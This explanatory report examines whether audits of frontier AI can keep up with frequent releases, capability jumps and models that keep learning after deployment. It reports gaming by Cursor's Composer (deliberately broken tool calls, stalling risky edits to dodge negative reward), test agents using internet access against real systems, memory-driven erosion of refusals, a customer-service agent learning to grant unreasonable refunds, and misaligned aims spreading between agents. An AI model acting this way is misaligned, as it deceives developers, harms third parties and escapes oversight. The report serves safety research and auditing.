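# Can audits of frontier AI keep pace with capability jumps and models that learn after release?

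## What a deployment audit covers and when it happens

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. An audit of such a model, or of its developer, tests safety claims against evidence. A deployment audit examines a proposal to give particular people a particular kind of access to an AI system. The people might be the company's own staff, a few vetted researchers or the general public, and the access might be a chat window or a full copy of the model. The audit takes place before access begins, and the auditors judge the system as it was during the examination.

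### From training to release

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run a neural network over a huge body of text and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions of the text. Pretraining is usually offline, which means the developer collects the data beforehand and doesn't change it during training. Shorter rounds of fine-tuning then train the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or do well at particular tasks. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. One checkpoint becomes the candidate for release. The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, test it before the developer opens it to customers.

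Customers use more than a model's weights. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the evaluation group Apollo Research, says audits should cover the whole AI system. Besides the model, a system includes its system prompt (standing instructions that come before every user's message) and any retrieval database (a store of documents that software searches for passages to give the model). These parts matter for safety because a model with no skill at attacking computer networks may gain some if the developer puts an attack tool's manual into its system prompt.

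### How an audit differs from an evaluation

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its propensities). Suppose a company trains a model partly on web pages and computer code, and offers it as a chatbot with no internet connection. An evaluator could connect a copy of the model to a browser inside a sealed test environment, give it a hundred tasks and count how many it completes.

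An auditor has a wider job than an evaluator. If the company claims that the public chatbot has no route to the internet, the auditor checks the claim against network settings, logs and interviews with staff. The auditor also checks that the version tested is the one customers use. The evaluator's result is one piece of evidence among several. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. It defines a frontier AI audit as including both, carried out by a third party with deep access to non-public information.

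Sharkey and colleagues use the word more loosely and count evaluations as a form of auditing, because an auditor can check compliance only against settled standards, and in many areas of AI safety the standards were still emerging. Little had changed three years later, when Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. So the news that an auditor has examined a model is not very informative by itself, since the audit could have been three weeks of test questions or many months inside the company.

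### Five kinds of audit

The 2023 framework starts from the harm that an AI system might do and works backwards through its causes. A system's effects come from its behaviour. Its behaviour depends on what it is able and inclined to do and on the opportunities it has. Behind these lie the training process, the data and computing power that went into it, and the decisions of the people in charge. Sharkey and colleagues propose five kinds of audit, each aimed at a different part of this chain:

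- AI system evaluations, which test capabilities and propensities during and after training
- training design audits, which cover the data, the computing power and the plan for a training run
- deployment audits, which cover who gets access to the system, when, and to which of its functions
- security audits, which cover theft, leaks, misuse and the possibility that a system copies itself out of the company's control
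- governance audits, which cover the institutions that make all these decisions and the incentives they face

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes a deployment audit as covering who gets access to a model, what kind of access they get and what the developer connects the system to, such as the internet or particular software. Those with access can be employees, outside auditors, the public or customers in certain countries, and their access can mean asking the model questions, fine-tuning it or holding its weights. A deployment audit guards against a developer deliberately giving a system too many opportunities, while a security audit guards against the developer doing so by accident. Evaluation results inform the deployment audit but don't decide it, because a score that is acceptable when fifty vetted researchers have access may be unacceptable when anyone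 can download the weights.

### What changes when a model gets a browser

Sharkey and colleagues define a system's affordances as the tools, access and resources, such as a browser, that give it opportunities to affect the world. They distinguish three sets of capabilities to describe the effect of affordances.

A system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could show under any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could show now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus anything it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

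The chatbot with no connection has web browsing among its absolute capabilities because it learned the skill in training. Browsing becomes a contextual capability only once the company attaches a browser. Things the chatbot can then do by browsing are reachable capabilities. The framework's example is six-digit addition by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a browser it could find a calculator page and get the sum right.

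The relation is easy to write down. Let K stand for a system's absolute capabilities and A for its current affordances. Let C(A) be the contextual and R(A) the reachable capabilities that go with A. Then

C(A) ⊆ R(A) ⊆ K.

If the developer adds a tool, A becomes a larger set A′. K stays the same, C(A′) is larger than C(A), and R(A′) is usually larger than R(A). R stays the same if the system could already have obtained the tool for itself. This exception matters for very capable models. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with researchers through a terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it is good enough at manipulation that it could persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities are large even before they do.

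A browser usually comes with a prompt that explains how to use it, and the framework treats prompts as part of the system, so the prompt can enlarge K as well. Either way, the earlier test results no longer describe what the system can do, even though nobody has changed the weights.

### Why the authors want every such change audited

Sharkey and colleagues say a model's affordances include its tools, the number of people and other systems it interacts with, the guardrails around it, and whether it trains on data it gathers while running. They recommend an audit, with risk assessments and evaluations, for any proposal to change one of these.

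Wider access is the simplest case. If a model can explain how to build a biological weapon, releasing it as a free download is far more dangerous than giving it to a few evaluators, even though the weights are identical. The authors therefore want developers to release a system in stages, starting with trusted researchers, with a new deployment audit before each stage. The early stages give evaluators time to estimate the system's absolute capabilities before it acquires large affordances.

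Guardrails reduce what users can do with a model, and removing them has the same effect as adding a tool. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers users on some sensitive topics. Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and its safeguards are lifted in some areas. An auditor who asked Fable 5 hacking questions through its public interface might partly be measuring Opus 4.8, and would learn little about Mythos 5.

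Internet access has also turned a capability into an action in a real case. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident in the institute's own testing. Staff gave AI agents an internet connection during a test of their hacking skills, to match the tools that an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. Since most runs passed without this happening, what an agent tends to do with an affordance matters too. According to the framework, such propensities are likely to be much harder to test than capabilities. One demonstration can prove that a system is able to do something, but establishing what it tends to do requires a representative sample of the situations it might meet.

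Testing a system once with every tool attached would not make later audits unnecessary. Sharkey and colleagues want evaluators to try dangerous combinations in controlled settings, but behavioural tests can show only that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities, not that it is absent, and nobody can list in advance all the tools that users will build. Cost is a stronger objection to auditing every change. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that their framework puts safety ahead of expense and political viability. They also want the amount of auditing to be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances, so someone must decide how much auditing each change needs.

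### The assumption that the system stays the same

Anyone who relies on a one-time audit assumes that the system now in use is the one the auditors examined. This can be false from the first day if the company deploys a different version from the one it gave the auditors. More often it becomes false later, which can happen in four ways.

Some systems keep learning while people use them, either by updating their weights on new data (online training) or by adding to a store of documents or memories that they consult later. Sharkey and colleagues point out that auditors can check a fixed dataset or database once, but have to keep checking one that grows during use.

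The developer may also update the system. A new system prompt can be enough to justify another audit, and so can a small amount of extra training. Sharkey and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a language model's performance using 0.1% to 1% of the compute used for pretraining. An auditor who judged updates by their size would not have reassessed that model. Brundage and colleagues report that, at the end of 2025, companies often updated their systems without giving third parties the access to reassess them. They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

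New tools, such as a browser, pose an added difficulty because someone other than the developer can supply them. Users can write scaffolding, which is software that passes a model's outputs to other programs or to other copies of the model. This can turn a chatbot into a system that acts by itself, even if the developer has changed nothing.

Finally, a stronger model may replace the old one or appear beside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, called them the company's most capable model. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or exceeded them on many evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Brundage and colleagues expect even the lightest of their four levels of audit to take a few weeks. A three-week audit of Fable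 5.1 begun the day its system card came out would have ended the day Opus 5.5's did. Anthropic did test Opus 5.5 separately before release, and found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in evaluations of chemical and biological risk. Nobody could have assumed that result beforehand, because relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, a limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August.

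### Who audits frontier models in late 2026

Developers still do most of the testing themselves and publish the results in system cards at release. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test some models, as do government bodies in Britain and the United States. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government may also ask developers for access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the arrangement is voluntary.

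Nearly all of this happens late. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself. A few companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI.

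*AISN #83* describes a voluntary White House accord on AI safety that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and by the time they do, the companies may be selling different models. This raises the question of whether auditors can renew their evidence as fast as the systems change.

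## Models that keep learning after release

Continual learning means that a system keeps adapting while people use it. The term usually covers lasting changes, through stored memory or changed weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to learning within one conversation.

### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by what changes as they learn. In-context learning lasts only for a session. The weights stay fixed, but the earlier conversation goes back into the model with each new message and affects the reply. Storage-based learning lasts longer because the system writes notes or files to an external store and reads them in later sessions. Chatbot memories work this way, as do coding agents that keep a file of instructions for themselves. In parameter-based learning, the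 system's own parameters, usually its weights, change in response to what happens in use. This category also includes agents that rearrange their own components.

One piece of notation covers all three levels. Let z be the system's internal state: the conversation so far, its stored memories, its weights and anything else it carries forward. The system draws its output y to an input x from a probability distribution

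p(y | z, x).

A frozen system does not change after release, so every copy gives the same spread of answers to the same question on any day. An auditor can therefore test one copy and report on all of them. Once a system changes with experience, two customers who ask the same product the same question can, in effect, be using different systems.

Learning after release here excludes one-off fine-tuning by users and new versions from the provider, because somebody has to decide to make those changes, but both can still put an audit out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) treats audit evidence as expiring whenever the provider changes the model. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of served models, recorded a slight dip in one OpenAI model's results two days before the company announced changes to it.

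Learning within a session and learning through memory are both in wide use, while Pacchiardi and colleagues describe learning through weight changes as still under research. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that most deployed systems keep their weights fixed during use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the difference to trust. Memories need few resources, and a person can inspect and undo them. Before routinely letting a model change its own weights, a company needs good ways to handle poisoned data, forgetting, testing and rollback. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a workaround that offers some of the benefit, in which companies train a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model.

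Research on updating models' weights during use is moving quickly. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), an openly available framework, trains a personal agent on its user's replies and corrections while the agent keeps working. But some claims in this field go beyond the evidence. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) screened more than 40 candidate papers and set a standard for claiming that a model has learned in deployment. Information the model met after release must change its later behaviour once the original text is gone, including after a delay and when the question is worded differently. Showing that a model has compressed information into its weights does not meet this standard. Even so, at least one company already sells a product whose weights change several times a day.

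### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. One of them, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which gives a model's actions numerical rewards and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from.

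The authors give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained on the rule learns to make no suggestions below that. An auditor can also see from the rule that it doesn't account for security, so a suggestion with a security flaw earns the full 0.75 if the user accepts it.

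Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint of its Tab model and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

The company later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the loop, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. An outside audit could enter at each step:

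1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions. An auditor could check what enters the training stream and what the company filters out.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards. An auditor could examine the reward rule for behaviour it encourages by accident.
3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the weights and makes the change. An auditor could compare the weights before and after.
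4. Staff run the new checkpoint against a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. An auditor could add safety tests and have the power to block a release.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again. An auditor could monitor the served model and keep a copy of every version.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%, but none of these figures measures safety.

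An auditor would naturally start with the tests in step four, but gains on the target task can hide losses elsewhere. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separate checks for lost capabilities, new undesirable behaviour and reasoning that has become harder to monitor, because a model can pass one and fail another. Researchers have also tried auditing the weight change in step three directly. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) presents a method that scores an update without querying the model or seeing the training data. It separated harmful updates from matched harmless ones with a score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The method compares an update with those from training runs that each had a single known objective, so it may do worse on a model that drifts by accident while learning something useful.

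Composer has picked up at least two habits that its developers didn't want. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward, so the tests before release had apparently missed it. Jackson and colleagues point out that users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that each such trick amounts to a bug report. This is a fair point about tricks that annoy users, but it doesn't cover behaviour that users like but that harms other people.

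Whether Composer belongs to Pacchiardi and colleagues' parameter-based level is debatable, because Cursor decides on each release. That helps auditors, since someone can still block a release. Composer is also a specialist product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later version 2.5 scored higher on a coding index than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at its lower reasoning settings, but the published results on learning in use are for version 1.5.

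### The case for continuous auditing

A model that learns from its users has no complete dataset for anyone to screen in advance. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that an attacker could feed such a model harmful lessons one at a time, which is harder to spot than a harmful dataset uploaded whole to a fine-tuning service. The blogger Sean Goedecke worries that patient attackers could plant a hidden trigger in many learning models and wait for one of them to gain access to something valuable, such as a payment system.

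When a model keeps learning after release, the weights in use are also no longer the ones that were tested. If Cursor released a Composer checkpoint every five hours, a three-week audit would end about a hundred versions after the one it began with. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by Fazl Barez, describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then spends six months learning from its users. Some of them are security researchers who discuss software flaws for good reasons. The assistant gets better at exploiting flaws, though nobody intended this, and the original safety report no longer describes the model in use.

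Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, so little comes afterwards to undo that work. The LessWrong post calls this the last-mover advantage of safety training, and a model that keeps learning after release loses it. Barez notes that the same weights hold a model's skills and its refusals, with no barrier between them. In his example, users occasionally push back against a refusal, some of them for legitimate reasons. A model that learns from user satisfaction could learn to treat people who push back as usually legitimate, and to give way. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes current safety training as highly fragile under later fine-tuning, and reports that limiting how far the weights move is not enough to protect it.

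If these arguments are right, an auditor needs standing access to the training data, the record of updates and the current weights. This would be expensive, and it fits poorly with laws that separate development from deployment. Frequent testing is also a problem because a model that keeps learning may adapt to tests it is given repeatedly, as Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* Testing a copy with its learning switched off would stop the model from learning directly from the test. But if the developer discards every checkpoint that fails, hundreds of rounds of testing will still select for models that pass.

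### Three ways a model's goals might change

The LessWrong post goes further and proposes three routes by which a model's goals, as well as its skills and refusals, could change in use. The authors present these as predictions.

One risk is that developers lose control over what a model generalises from its training. They can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct, but a model that learns on the job gets whatever rewards the job offers. The authors compare this to people becoming less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious signs of AI writing, a skill a teacher would not have chosen to teach it.

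Another is value systematisation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its various values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. A model might start reflecting on its goals because two of them conflict or it meets a situation that its instructions don't cover. Today's chatbots can reason like this within a session, but they lose the conclusions afterwards unless something stores them. A model with lasting memory could keep them. The authors acknowledge that other researchers disagree with them about whether reflection would set off this process.

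Goals could also spread between copies of a model through shared memories or shared weight updates. This has already happened indirectly, when chatbot personas persuaded users to pass on prompts that recreate the persona elsewhere. Shared memory would remove the need for a human go-between.

All three routes are more dangerous if a model can drift arbitrarily far from its tested version and if nobody can read what it has learned. Notes in plain English are safer on both counts than changes to billions of weights. The paper considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public a model with unlimited and unreadable updates. It also identifies benefits of continual learning, since stored memories give monitors more to read and a developer who sees a model misbehave could correct it quickly.

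### What experiments have found so far

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that safety behaviour can weaken as a system learns. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by storing experience, training on their own data or reorganising their work.

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without these notes. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, and the notes came from ordinary programming work.

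A second experiment ran a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it with ten questions after every tenth round. The agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, so an auditor who tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The logs showed that the collapse happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

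Changing the weights had a more gradual effect. The researchers took two small open models that invent their own coding tasks and train on the solutions. They ran each model for 200 steps and tested it every ten steps on a standard set of harmful requests. Safety fell steadily even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous text would not have helped. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests instead removing the examples that push a model furthest from its safety training, whatever they are about.

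Shao and colleagues also had an optimiser rearrange the steps in an agent's workflow to improve its coding. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new workflow looked harmless. The drop came from a step that compared several draft answers and picked the most detailed, which was sometimes the most dangerous.

The remedies tested only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, brought its refusal rate back up from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

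Misaligned aims can also pass between agents through memory. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted agents with misaligned goals or values, then had ordinary agents use the notes they stored. The later agents picked up the resulting aims and acted on them in 58% of runs when the original prompt stated the goal explicitly, and in 18% when it described only values.

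These experiments show that erosion can happen without an attacker and can be sudden, but their percentages shouldn't be read as rates for commercial products. Shao and colleagues used simulated users and often small sets of questions, and Das and colleagues supplied the bad goals themselves. None of the experiments shows a model revising its own values through reflection. The clearest case in a product with real users is Composer's pair of tricks, which were a nuisance but not dangerous.

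### Evaluating the path as well as the starting point

Ideally an auditor would test a learning system after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately to each user. Based on Chan's imagined scenarios, the 500 largest American companies would produce 720,000 new versions a day if each had its own model and updated it every minute.

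They propose evaluating trajectories instead, meaning the paths that a system's behaviour takes as it learns. To describe a trajectory, they reduce the system's internal state z to a behavioural profile b, a list of measured capabilities (such as skill at planning) and propensities (such as how often it refuses harmful requests). Before release, evaluators would map the profiles that the system could reach and how likely it is to reach them. After release, they would forecast which profile a particular copy is heading towards.

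The mapping takes place in a sandbox, a closed environment in which the system learns over many simulated sessions. Evaluators can script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own tasks. At intervals they switch off the learning, test the system and record its profile. Each run produces a series of system states, the experiences that followed them and the measured profiles. The evaluators use this data to train a second model, the predictive monitor. The monitor forecasts a system's profile some number of steps ahead, based on its present state and likely next inputs. It should also report the uncertainty of each forecast.

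A simple version of the measuring step already exists. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested an agent that converts database code from one system to another, using the same set of tasks after every 50 stored experiences. After seven batches, its score had improved by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the fifth checkpoint, the agent switched from consulting specifications to copying an example, but its score moved only from 0.150 to 0.152, so an auditor who tracked only the score would have missed the switch.

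Forecasting is harder, and Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that might defeat it. The first is chaos. In a chaotic system a tiny difference in the starting state grows exponentially, which is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. If the difference is d₀ at the start, after n updates it is roughly

dₙ = d₀e^(λn),

where λ is the rate of growth. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once the difference reaches D. It is then good for about ln(D/d₀)/λ updates. Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps very little. If differences double with each update, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 updates.

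The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. The one it reaches depends on its starting state and its experiences. If every sandbox run ends in good behaviour, the system may be safe, or the evaluators may not have tested the experiences that lead to worse behaviour. The refund incident is a small example of such an experience.

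Nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are for real AI systems. A single pair of diverging runs would demonstrate chaos, but no number of runs without divergence can rule it out. One proposal is therefore for developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict, such as updates that shrink differences instead of magnifying them, or circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a forecast becomes unreliable.

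### A model that updates every day

Suppose a company has one shared model and updates it every night. Before release, evaluators run 20 sandboxed copies through 30 simulated days each, testing each copy every fifth day. This requires 600 updates, 120 rounds of tests and 600 days of realistic simulated user activity. Simulating the users may be the biggest problem. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor trains on live interactions because users are the hardest part of its environment to simulate. If the simulated users were unrealistic, the model would learn different things in the sandbox than it does after release.

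Twenty runs may also be too few. Suppose a failure like the refund incident has a 2% chance of occurring in any 30-day run. The chance that it occurs in none of the 20 runs is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The evaluators would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With thousands of separately learning copies in use, it would happen to dozens of customers in the first month.

After release, the monitor would make a new forecast each night. If the forecast's error doubled daily, the tenfold improvement in measurement would give auditors about three more days of warning. That could still be useful, since it is enough time to stop the updates and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

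For a single shared model, however, it is simpler to test each version before releasing it. Cursor does this every five hours with ordinary performance tests, and a short set of safety tests could run alongside them. Forecasts would then be most useful for deciding when to repeat slow examinations, such as weeks of expert probing for help with biological weapons. The argument for trajectories is much stronger when every customer's copy learns separately, because testing every copy is infeasible. So far the proposal is mostly a research plan. Its one example of a working monitor predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a single conversation.

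Limiting the drift may be easier than forecasting it. Barez suggests that regulators could require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its tested version, with a new evaluation if it strays. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment. It proposes a strict form of Barez's idea, in which weight updates provably stay within limits and leave the released file unchanged. But a model that has learned something behaves differently even if the released file is the same, so a certificate about its behaviour would need a separate check.

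### If most weights stay fixed, how much does this matter?

A sceptic could reply that all this is premature, and that auditors should test each new version and deal with continual learning only when it arrives. Most large models still run with fixed weights. Barez, who argues for continuous auditing, wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably far off by the standards of the field. Samuel Knoche's *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that it may be closer than most people assume, but this is a forecast.

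The objection holds for weights but is weaker for memory, which is already in wide use. The coding agent that stopped refusing almost half of the harmful requests had fixed weights, and so did the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds. An auditor who tests a chatbot with an empty memory sees how it behaves for a new customer, but it may behave rather differently for someone who has used it for two years.

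Memory is at least easier to correct than a model's weights. Barez points out that someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer can also clear a store of notes and return to the tested system, but this loses everything useful in the notes. It is harder to find out beforehand which notes do harm. The strategies that weakened the coding agent's refusals were about programming, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content might have approved them all. Auditors could fill a test copy with invented memories, but according to the LessWrong post, these probably would not resemble months of real experience, in which each event depends on earlier ones.

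The same post describes a scenario in which companies keep the models that learn most freely mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots to the public. The post calls this plausible if neither competitors nor regulators push companies to do otherwise, but leaves its likelihood uncertain. Customers would then have models with fixed weights, much as they do now. The models that changed most would be used inside the companies, and an audit of the public release would not cover them.

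## How capability jumps arise and how well they can be foreseen

Even customers who use models with fixed weights get a new model every few months, and auditors need some idea of how much stronger it will be. Past releases are a good guide when capabilities grow steadily, even if quickly. A capability jump is a rise that is large compared with the recent trend, so an auditor who plans from past releases will not expect it.

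Suppose a model's score on some measure of capability grew along a straight line, a + bt, until time t₀. After that, the score is

y(t) = a + bt + J + c(t − t₀),

where b is the old rate of growth, J is the size of a jump and c is any lasting acceleration. The difference between J and c matters for planning. A jump calls for one extra round of testing, whereas an acceleration shortens the useful life of every later audit. But one high score after t₀ could come from either, so it takes several more models to tell them apart. It is also possible that neither happened, and that the jump came from the way somebody calculated the score.

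### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this last possibility in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities emergent and said that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from scoring rules that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. With partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

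If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the success rate from about 1% to 12%, and raising it to 0.97 lifts the rate to 54%. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a leap to someone who scores only completed tasks.

Both sides had a point that auditors can use. In a 20-step attack on a computer network, the attacker cares about completing the whole attack, and a jump in completed attacks is real whatever caused it. But an auditor who had been measuring success on single steps could have foreseen the jump.

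### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which has since become the most widely discussed measure in forecasts of AI progress. Their organisation, the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives AI agents software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

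To find it, METR fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a human expert takes, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff first use a small set of practice tasks to work out which tools and software bring out the model's abilities. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

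A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

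Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. With the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time is 196.5 days over the whole period (about 3.6-fold growth a year) and 130.8 days since 2023 (about 6.9-fold). With the 2025 task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, with an uncertainty range of 129 to 211. Changing the mix of tasks was therefore enough to make recent progress look noticeably faster.

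The doubling time is still better established than any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people who set the human times were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger experts took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that the analysis did not test.

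The scale used to measure capability can also create an apparent jump or hide a real one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that crosses this range will appear to leap ahead on a chart of time horizons, even if its underlying ability rose by an ordinary amount.

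### Combining many benchmarks into one index

The main alternative is a capability index, which covers more than software. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It relies on item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

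where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all known results at once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside explainer, points out that this makes it possible to estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so nobody has to run every test on every model.

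The units are arbitrary, set by the research group Epoch AI, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 a score of 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 a score of 150. An index can also miss the change an auditor most wants to know about. If a model became much better at hacking and at nothing else, its score might hardly change on an index made up mostly of mathematics, science and general coding.

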